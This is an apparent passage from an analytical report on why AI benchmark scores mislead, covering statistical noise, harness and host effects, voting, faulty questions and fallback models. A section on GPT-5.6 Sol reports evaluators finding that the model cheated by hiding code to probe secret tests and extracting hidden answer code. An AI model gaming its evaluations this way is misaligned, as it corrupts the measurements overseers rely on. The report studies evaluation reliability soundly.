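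LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests for inspection and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked far lower. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to human voters. The high rating may well have accurately measured how much voters liked that model, but it did not apply to the model people could download, and collecting more votes would not have changed that.

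LMArena promised to tighten its rules. A developer that wants an Arena score for a model it has not yet released must now confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had fudged the Llama 4 results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. LeCun did not lead that team, and his account does not establish which scores were affected or by how much. Meta's best-known denial came in April 2025, when Ahmad Al-Dahle, then its head of generative AI, rejected claims that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed reports of uneven quality to public services that were still adjusting how they ran the models. His denial is compatible with LeCun's account, because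 training on test questions is different from using different models for different benchmarks.

Using a different version for each benchmark can mislead even when every score is accurate and free of noise. In an invented example, a developer has two versions of a model:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version X | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Version Y | 64 | 66 | 65 |
| Published table | 70 | 66 | 68 |

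A rival that scores 67 on both tests is better on average than either version, but it appears worse than the model in the published table. Rerunning X on coding and Y on mathematics would reproduce both published scores, so the 3-point inflation becomes visible only when someone runs the released version on both tests.

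## How much of a score difference is chance or a difference in sampling?

Chance affects a model's scores even if its developer tests a single version, runs it once and publishes every result. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the sample of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to the same question.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the n questions of a benchmark as a random draw from an imaginary, unlimited supply. Each question has an expected score x, which is the share of attempts the model would get right in the long run. A single attempt adds random error around x, with variance σ². The variance of the benchmark score is then:

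Var(score) = [Var(x) + average σ²] / n

Adding questions shrinks both terms of the variance. Asking each question K times and averaging the answers divides only the second term by K. In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. A second attempt at every question cuts the total variance by a third, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

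### The standard error of a lead

If a model makes one attempt at each question and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score covers both kinds of noise:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score should contain the true value about 95% of the time. For the lead of model A over model B, there are two formulas. The unpaired one needs only the two standard errors:

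SE of the lead = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The paired one applies when both models answered the same questions, and uses the correlation r between their results question by question:

SE of the lead = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so r, the correlation between two models' scores on each question, is usually positive, and the paired standard error is smaller than the unpaired one. If model A scores 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and model B scores 87%, their standard errors are 2.1 and 2.4 points.

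| Comparison | Standard error of the 3-point lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 3.2 points | −3.3 to +9.3 |
| Paired, r = 0.5 | 2.3 points | −1.5 to +7.5 |

Both intervals include zero, so neither comparison shows a difference. A answers 178 questions correctly and B answers 172. With a correlation of about 0.5, both models get 165 questions right and both get 13 wrong, which leaves 13 that only A gets right and 7 that only B does. The models' results differ only on those 20 questions, and a fair coin tossed 20 times splits 13 to 7 or more unevenly about 26% of the time.

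A reader needs question-level results, or at least the correlation, to use the paired formula. Launch tables rarely include either. Miller recommends that developers publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations along with the scores.

The same quantities tell a tester in advance how many questions a comparison needs. To detect a true lead δ in 80% of cases, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal, the number is:

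n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

Here v is the variance of the difference between the models on a single question, about 0.10 in the paired example. Detecting a 3-point lead then takes about 890 questions. With 198 questions, a tester can reliably detect only leads of 6.4 points or more. Miller's example, with slightly different assumptions, gives 969 questions, and he suggests at least 1,000 for new benchmarks.

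Few benchmark papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models. Only 16.0% of the 445 used such methods. *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the review, warns that reported differences could therefore be due to chance. Some differences are certainly too large for that, such as a 20-point lead on a thousand questions. The review stops at 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it does not measure how often launch announcements include error bars.

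Readers can mistake noise for an effect even when the original source warns them. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* cited the 74% to 80% range from the gpt-oss trial as an example of how much configuration matters, but omitted Epoch AI's caveat that 198 questions were too few for these differences to be significant.

### More runs or more questions?

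According to Epoch AI, testers usually run GPQA-Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results. How much this helps depends on whether the reader cares about accuracy on these 198 questions, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, or on science questions in general, which it calls generalized accuracy.

Suppose each model's score in the example above varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. A tester runs each model 16 times and again finds averages of 90% and 87%. The standard error of the lead on these questions is 0.35 points, so A is clearly better at them. For the wider set of questions, the standard error falls only from 2.3 to 1.8 points, so a 3-point lead is still not significant. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and the tester can reduce it only by adding more questions.

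NIST's *New Report*, which announced its work on statistical models, points out that many evaluators don't specify whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. They often divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √n in either case, which gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST also fitted mixed models to the results of 22 leading language models. The mixed models estimate the language models' abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. They give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions about the data.

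They also separate noise between attempts from noise between questions. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, reading tables and spotting invalid arguments. The models were more consistent from one attempt to the next on the table questions, but those questions differed more from each other. Extra attempts would therefore improve the precision of the argument score more than that of the table score, and extra questions would do the reverse.

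Prediction noise is large for agents, which take many steps to complete a task and can go wrong at any of them. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run. They conclude that reported improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

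*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. The number of runs needed quadruples when the gain is halved. A run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points gives the same numbers if the 500 tasks are treated as fixed, so they seem to apply only to gains on those tasks. Showing that a model is 1 point better at software repair in general would also take more tasks.

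Setting the temperature to 0 does not always remove prediction noise. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the standard deviation between runs was still above 1.5 points at that setting. Miller also gives a theoretical objection. Suppose a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions of a true-or-false test. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is exactly as noisy as before, but averaging repeated runs no longer reduces the noise. The model's average score may also change, because the model behaves differently at temperature 0.

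### Groups of related questions

The formulas above assume independent questions, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one problem into several languages. If a model misinterprets a passage, it may get every question about it wrong. Miller used results from Anthropic models to compare ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for such clusters. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.1 times as large.

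If each cluster has m questions and the correlation between results within a cluster is ρ, clustering multiplies the variance of the score by roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.74 for a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of each school problem from a template. At that correlation, ten versions each of ten templates carry about as much information as 13 independent problems. In Qiu's trials, the standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.24 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

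SWE-bench Verified takes all its tasks from 12 software projects. For the median submission, differences between projects explain only 3.4% of the variation in results. Even so, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects measure a submission's overall score only about as precisely as 26 tasks picked at random.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. Intervals that Qiu calculated by resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from other models' published results on the same benchmark, which restored the coverage to about 95%.

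### Small benchmarks

Error bars of 1.96 standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often 95% intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, they contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions, less often.

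The formula fails most obviously for scores at or near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 30 out of 30 questions right, p = 1, so the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, which would imply that the model is certainly perfect. The same problem occurs when a model never fails a safety test. For 30 out of 30, the Wilson interval, an older method for proportions, runs from 89% to 100%. A simple Bayesian method that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely gives almost the same answer. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method for a single model, and Bayesian intervals for comparing two models on a small benchmark.

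Miller's advice assumes a large number of questions, so the disagreement is mostly about how many count as large. For a score of 90% on 198 questions, the ordinary interval is 85.8% to 94.2% and the Wilson interval is 85.0% to 93.4%. The choice of method hardly matters with that many questions, but it matters a good deal for a mathematics contest with 30.

### Several attempts at each question

Averaging repeated attempts makes an estimate of the same quantity more precise, but other ways of combining attempts produce a different quantity. Pass@k, for example, counts an item as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 40% chance of success on every attempt at every item has a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@4 of 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. A table that lists this model's pass@4 of 87% beside a better model's pass@1 of 60% would rank the two models in the wrong order.

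No fixed conversion exists between the two scores, because the gain depends on how the successes are spread over the items. The last column of this table uses a stricter measure called pass^k, which requires every one of the k attempts to succeed:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance on every item | 40% | 87% | 2.6% |
| Always solves 40% of items, never the rest | 40% | 40% | 40% |

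Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, reports that the best runs of Claude Opus and Qwen both scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task, but that Qwen could not repeat this reliably in its other runs.

Pass@k is a reasonable measure when something can pick out the successful attempt, as a test suite does for some programming work. It is also reasonable for measuring the risk from an attacker who can keep trying to get past a model's safeguards. It overstates how useful a model is when nobody can tell which of its answers is right.

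In majority voting, a model attempts a question many times and the tester marks only its most common answer. Choosing that answer doesn't require knowing the right one. With 64 attempts, the method is called cons@64, short for consensus, and takes 64 times as much computation as one attempt. Voting helps when a model's errors are scattered. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each, the right answer will almost always win a vote of 64. If it instead gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, the right answer will win only about 5% of votes.

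### The Grok 3 charts

In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched its Grok 3 models with a chart of results on AIME 2025. The chart showed two of them ahead of o3-mini-high, which Analytics Insight's *Is xAI’s Grok 3 Claim Under Fire?* describes as OpenAI's best-performing model. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives the figures:

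| Model | pass@1 | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6 | not shown |

OpenAI employees objected that xAI had left out o3-mini-high's cons@64 score, which is based on a vote over 64 answers. The o3-mini-high score of 86.6 came from MathArena, a separate leaderboard, and did not use a vote of 64. Grok 3 was 6.7 points ahead of o3-mini-high when only Grok 3 used voting, and 9.3 points behind when neither did. Voting added 16 points to Grok 3's score and 8.8 to Grok 3 mini's, enough to reverse the order of the two models. Because the gain differs between models, nobody can work out o3-mini-high's missing score by adding a standard number of points for voting.

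Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, insisted the company had reported its data accurately, according to Tech Edition's *Did xAI mislead the public about Grok 3's benchmarks?* (2025). Even if every number in the chart is accurate, that does not make the comparison fair. LatestLY (2025) notes that OpenAI had earlier published similarly misleading charts, though these compared its own models with each other.

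The corrected comparison is also weak evidence, because AIME 2025 has only 30 questions. Even in a paired comparison, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores on each question, a 9.3-point lead between single runs has a standard error of about 7 points. Averaging several runs would reduce the standard error, but 30 questions would still be a small sample of competition mathematics.

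### When two models answer different sets of questions

OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified scores for o3 and o4-mini cover only 477 of the 500 tasks. Counting the 23 missing tasks as failures multiplies a score by 477/500, or 0.954, so 70% would become 66.8%. Counting them all as solved would raise it to 71.4%. These are the lowest and highest possible scores on the full benchmark for a model that scored 70% on the 477 tasks. If the missing tasks resemble the others, the best estimate is still 70%, but tasks that are hard to set up may also be harder or easier to solve than average.

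Comparing both models on the 477 tasks they share avoids the guesswork. A rival that solved 70% of all 500 tasks could have solved anywhere from 68.6% to 73.4% of those 477, so the adjustment may matter when scores are close. The comparison requires the rival's task-by-task results and a list of the missing tasks. The results are often available; Qiu found them for 135 submissions in SWE-bench's public records.

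### False winners among many comparisons

A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single comparison. If two equally good models take 20 independent tests, the probability of a significant difference on at least one test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so someone who looks for a test on which one model wins significantly will usually find one.

Comparing more models also makes it more likely that chance alone will produce a statistically significant difference. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 90% on questions like those in GPQA-Diamond, and the correlation between any two models' results is 0.5. Their highest and lowest scores will differ by 4.6 points on average. The ordinary threshold for a significant paired difference is 4.2 points, so more than half of such comparisons will include at least one model that appears significantly better than another when the two are equally accurate.

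The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the threshold for each pair falls to 0.11%, and the lead required rises from 4.2 points to about 7. This keeps the risk of even one false winner below 5%, but the correction will miss many real differences.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false winners among all declared winners. It uses each comparison's p-value, which is the probability of a score gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. The tester ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and, for a limit of 5%, finds the largest one that is no greater than 5% times its rank divided by m. The tester counts that result and every result with a smaller p-value as significant. For example, if five comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.015,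 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, four are significant at the 5% level without correction, three with Benjamini-Hochberg and only the first with Bonferroni.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons to its main tests. It labels separate analyses of individual benchmarks exploratory and leaves their p-values uncorrected. The result of a correction depends on which comparisons the tester chooses to treat as one family. The correction also works only if the tester counts every comparison made. If a developer ran 20 tests and published three, the correct Bonferroni threshold would be 0.25% (5% divided by 20), but counting only the published tests would give 1.7%. A reader who saw only the three results could not detect the error.

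## How far do testing conditions move a model's score?

Testers make choices at every step of a test run, from wording the prompt to marking the answer, and these choices can raise or lower a model's score. Measuring each score more precisely does not remove these differences in testing conditions.

These choices do little harm to a comparison if they affect both models equally. If new conditions add the same number of points to both scores, A's lead over B stays the same. B overtakes A only if the new conditions help B more than A by a margin larger than A's lead. Conditions that would help both models equally can still mislead if only one model is tested under them, as when GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning and its rivals did not.

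The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found a very uneven effect when it tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a set of programming tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives their scores in Terminus 2, a harness that offers only a command line, and in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 12.4 |
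| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 14.7 |

Mini scores 0.9 points above nano in one harness and 1.4 points below it in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The drop in the full model's lead over nano, from 13.1 points to 2.6, is less likely to be chance.

### The prompt, the harness and the tools

A model can lose points for not following a prompt's formatting instructions. Epoch AI gives no points on GPQA-Diamond unless the model states its answer in the required form. Yi-34B-Chat and a small Mistral model averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Modern reasoning models rarely have this problem. The 74% to 80% range in Epoch AI's gpt-oss trial could have been due to chance.

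Testers sometimes give one model a prompt that the others don't get. For the programming benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI told Astra to keep its code clean and avoid unnecessary tests. OpenAI adapted these instructions from its own product and says it didn't optimise them for the benchmark, but its footnote doesn't give Astra's score without them.

The harness has a larger effect when a task takes many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The chart behind these figures, as described by The Decoder, compares three harnesses and shows scores from about 55% to 72%. Results from two models and three harnesses show that large effects occur, but not how large they usually are. Scores from a single tester can also become incomparable over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that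 its harness for this benchmark was significantly upgraded in February 2026.

A table that mixes harnesses can widen or narrow a model's lead. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests how well models answer questions about large programs, lists scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in their developers' harnesses and in a shared one. GPT-5.4 leads by 7.5 points when each model uses its developer's harness and by 6.3 when both use the shared one. Its lead would be 10.8 points if only GPT-5.4 used its developer's harness, and 3.0 if only Opus did.

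The tools inside a harness also affect scores. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab tested models on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim. GPT-5.5 always sends several actions at once, but Claude models do so only if the tester switches that option on. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of tasks with the option on and 13.9% with it off, which cut its lead over GPT-5.5 from 5.2 percentage points to 0.9.

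### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people. The organisation behind the benchmark, ARC Prize, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on games that it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results:

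| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model chooses notes to carry forward from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, explains that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and summarises long conversations instead of cutting them. Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best Standard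 run.

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used a different harness, but many readers never saw it. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison without this caveat.

The method from the start of the report splits Astra's apparent lead of 92.1 points into two parts. Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points when both use the Standard harness, and changing Astra's harness adds the other 37.2. So Astra is much better than Sol at these games, but about two-fifths of the advertised gap comes from the difference in harness.

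Sol also scores higher with better memory. On the benchmark's public games, OpenAI raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% by keeping the model's reasoning and summarising long conversations. The launch table reports results on different games, so the 25-point gain does not establish what Sol would have scored there.

Another company's claim suggests that the order of rival models may depend even more on the harness. In the Standard harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, 32.5 points below Astra. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with the company's own harness, but this figure needs independent confirmation. If it holds on the same games, both models score close to the maximum when each has a harness that suits it, so the benchmark can no longer separate them.

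ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a consistent interface for comparing models, while OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings of real products. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier private reasoning, so a harness that discards it may lower their scores more than those of other models, even when every model uses the same harness. The ARC Prize leaderboard now labels the results from each harness separately.

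### Reasoning effort and budgets

Effort settings with the same name can mean different things. On Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, "high" effort for reasoning models from companies other than OpenAI means a budget of 4,096 tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. OpenAI's models use that company's own "high" setting. More effort also does not always raise a model's score. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort.

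Many launch tables therefore give each model's best result. OpenAI reports the maximum score at any effort level, so it lists Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9% (at high effort) instead of 98.6% (at max effort). Picking the best of six levels also tends to inflate the score slightly through chance. Readers may be unable to buy the setting that produced the score. According to TNW, OpenAI changed Sol's score on a test of software attacks from 5.5% to 11.5% after launch, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that it does not sell.

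A limit on steps or tokens favours a model that works quickly. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, and it wrote about 37,000 tokens per task. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6%, but it wrote 224,000 tokens and cost about $72 per task, compared with $26 for GPT-5.5. At GPT-5.5's level of token use, every Claude model scored lower than GPT-5.5, so an evaluator could truthfully rank either company first by choosing the budget.

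### The company that hosts the model

Testers usually reach a model over the internet, through an interface that may leave out some of the model's features. Developers report that the choice of interface can greatly affect scores. Epoch AI cites a gain of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from OpenAI's newer interface, and a 23-point gain that MiniMax reported for its own model on tau-bench, a test of customer service agents. Epoch AI's description of its methods lists the older interface for OpenAI's models, so its independent scores for them may be slightly low.

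Several providers may host the same open model. To measure how much the provider affects scores, Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, kept everything else constant and averaged four runs. According to The Decoder's reading of Epoch's chart, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty answers or cut them off early.

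Failed requests can create a gap of 40 points between hosts even when they run equally capable models. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them as wrong, so a model that gets 80% of questions right would score 40% if half of its answers never arrived. Epoch AI normally makes sure that no errors remain before it publishes a score, so its regular results should not contain gaps this large. A less careful tester could still rank GLM-4.6 below a much weaker model with a more reliable host.

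Hosts can also run the same model at different numerical precision. Storing each of the model's internal numbers with fewer bits saves memory, but the rounding can change its answers. Even the way a host divides a model among several chips has a small but measurable effect. Epoch AI did not measure the effect of reduced precision separately. To detect it, an outsider would need a correctly working copy of the model and technical details that many hosts do not provide. Developers mostly host their closed models themselves, so differences between hosts mainly affect comparisons that include open models.

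### Comparing developers' scores with independent ones

Despite all these differences, Epoch AI found no significant discrepancy between reported scores and its own when it checked eight models on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5 and Epoch AI measured 84.5%, while the figures for DeepSeek R1 were 71.5% and 71.7%. Among scores reported by the developers themselves, Llama 4 Maverick's had the largest gap, with 69.8% reported and 67% measured. Epoch AI also found no sign that developers had inflated their scores by majority voting.

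Its test could have detected a smaller discrepancy by comparing results question by question. The standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points allow for luck in which questions are in the benchmark, but the developers and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so that luck affects both scores alike.

There is a clear gap for an older model that was not among the eight, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Anthropic claimed 65%, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of about 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the difference to test settings but cannot identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

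Scores also differed on programming tasks. When CAIS tried to reproduce OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro results in Codex, its scores for the three sizes of GPT-5.4 were 3.0, 3.7 and 0.3 points lower than OpenAI's.

Developers can report different scores for the same rival model. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, found that Anthropic and Google both listed Claude Opus 5 at 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, while Meta listed it at 68.3%. Google had copied Anthropic's number. OpenAI gave Opus 5 70.2% and its own Astra 72.6%. Astra leads by 2.4 points in OpenAI's table but would trail by 2.8 if OpenAI had used Anthropic's figure. OpenAI explains in a footnote that Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading. OpenAI also used only the tasks that work without internet access, which number 82 of the 108 according to *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents.

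### Full credit, partial credit and wrong marks

Even when both models face the same tasks under the same conditions, there may be more than one way to score them. Each task in OSWorld 2.0 has an average of 27 checkpoints. If s is the share of the available points that a model earns on a task, and N is the number of tasks, *RSIAgent* defines the two usual scores as:

Partial score = 100 × (sum of s over all tasks) / N

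Binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

The two scores put these models from *OSWorld 2.0* in opposite orders:

| Model | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 |

GPT-5.5 earned no points on 19% of tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7, but Opus finished more of the tasks it made progress on. The binary score matters more to someone who wants to hand over a job completely, while the partial score matters more to someone who will check and finish the work, provided the checkpoints reflect useful progress. Neither lead is statistically secure. With 108 tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, the 5.2-point binary lead has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

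The same thing happens when Claude Opus 4.8's binary score of 20.6 and partial score of 54.8 are compared with the scores in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which introduces models built to operate computers. The largest, Qwen-CUA-Max, scores 21.2 and 53.3. It leads on the binary score and trails on the partial score, but its binary lead amounts to less than one task out of 108, and different teams ran the two models.

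Automatic checkers also reject some correct work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) used two AI judges and two groups of people to review 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The agent had succeeded in 10.7% of the attempts, and the task was broken in another 4.7%. The error rate ranged from none of 24 attempts on WorkArena to 21.7% on two other benchmarks. They reviewed no attempts marked as successes, so the audit cannot show whether scores are too low overall.

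If the same share of every model's recorded failures are successes that the checker wrongly rejected, correcting them does not change the ranking. Suppose two models score 60% and 50%, and that share is 10.7%. The corrected scores are 64.3% and 55.4%, so the lead shrinks by about a point. The order could reverse only if the checker wrongly rejected the lower-scoring model's way of solving tasks more often than the other's.

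### Faulty questions

Some benchmark questions have wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or marking rules that reject correct answers. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, propose a way to find these questions from models' results. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too. A question with a low or negative correlation with the rest may therefore be faulty. For example, the best models may fail it because its answer key is wrong. The Stanford team used this method to pick 50 questions from each of nine benchmarks for human review. On the benchmark where it worked best, reviewers found faults in 84% of the 50 questions.

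Reviewers judged about 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be invalid, nearly all because of the marking. For one question, the marking software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Faults can also raise a model's score when it misunderstands a prompt. One prompt in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds got better marks.

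Stanford University's *Researchers work to squash ‘fantastic bugs’ hidden in AI benchmarks* (December 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after one benchmark, GSM8K, was corrected. Truong and colleagues credit the result to an earlier audit by Vendrow and colleagues, which found about 5% of the questions invalid. The university's article extends this rate to "thousands of benchmarks", but Truong and colleagues examined about 10,000 questions in nine benchmarks.

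A small share of faulty questions can reorder models that get nearly all the sound questions right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys. Model A gets 940 of the 950 sound questions right and happens to match the wrong key 10 times, for a score of 95%. Model B gets 930 right and matches the wrong key 30 times, for a score of 96%. Removing the faulty questions puts A ahead, 98.9% to 97.9%.

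The method still needs expert reviewers to decide which questions to remove, because a sound question that tests an unusual skill may also correlate poorly with the rest. Removing such a question on statistics alone would unfairly lower the scores of models that have that skill.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring had a far larger effect when METR, an organisation that tests leading models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

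METR (2026) found that Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests checked. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
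|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer points out that, under the usual rule, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6 and probably ahead of Mythos. The rule matters more for Sol than for its rivals because METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

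None of the three rules measures exactly what Sol can do. Counting cheating as failure ignores the possibility that Sol might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for finding the answer instead of working it out. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

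METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models in software and research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so another tester might find a different cheating rate for the same model.

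### Services that use a second model

Sometimes more than one model contributes to a score. When OpenAI tested Claude Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of health questions, it used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, wherever Anthropic's service blocked Fable from answering. OpenAI's table lists the combined score, 58.1%, under Fable's name.

If the service refuses a share f of the questions, the main model scores a on the rest and the fallback model scores b on the refused ones, the combined score is:

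Score = (1 − f) × a + f × b

With invented values of 5% for f, 60% for a and 56% for b, the service scores 59.8%. If the tester instead counted refusals as failures, it would score 57%. A single model scoring 58% would rank below the service in the first case and above it in the second.

One objection is that a table should not rank a model with a fallback model beside single models, because the pair's score does not show how good either model is. Defenders can reply that customers buy a service and care about its answers, whichever model wrote them. That reply is convincing if the service switches models for customers as it did in the test, and at the advertised price. If the tester added the fallback, the score may be for a combination that nobody can buy.

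A reader cannot tell from even a genuine service score which company trained the better model. To compare the models, the reader would need both companies' results on the 95% of questions that the main model answered itself, and would still not know how that model would have done on the other 5%.

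## Does a higher score show more ability or more preparation for the test?

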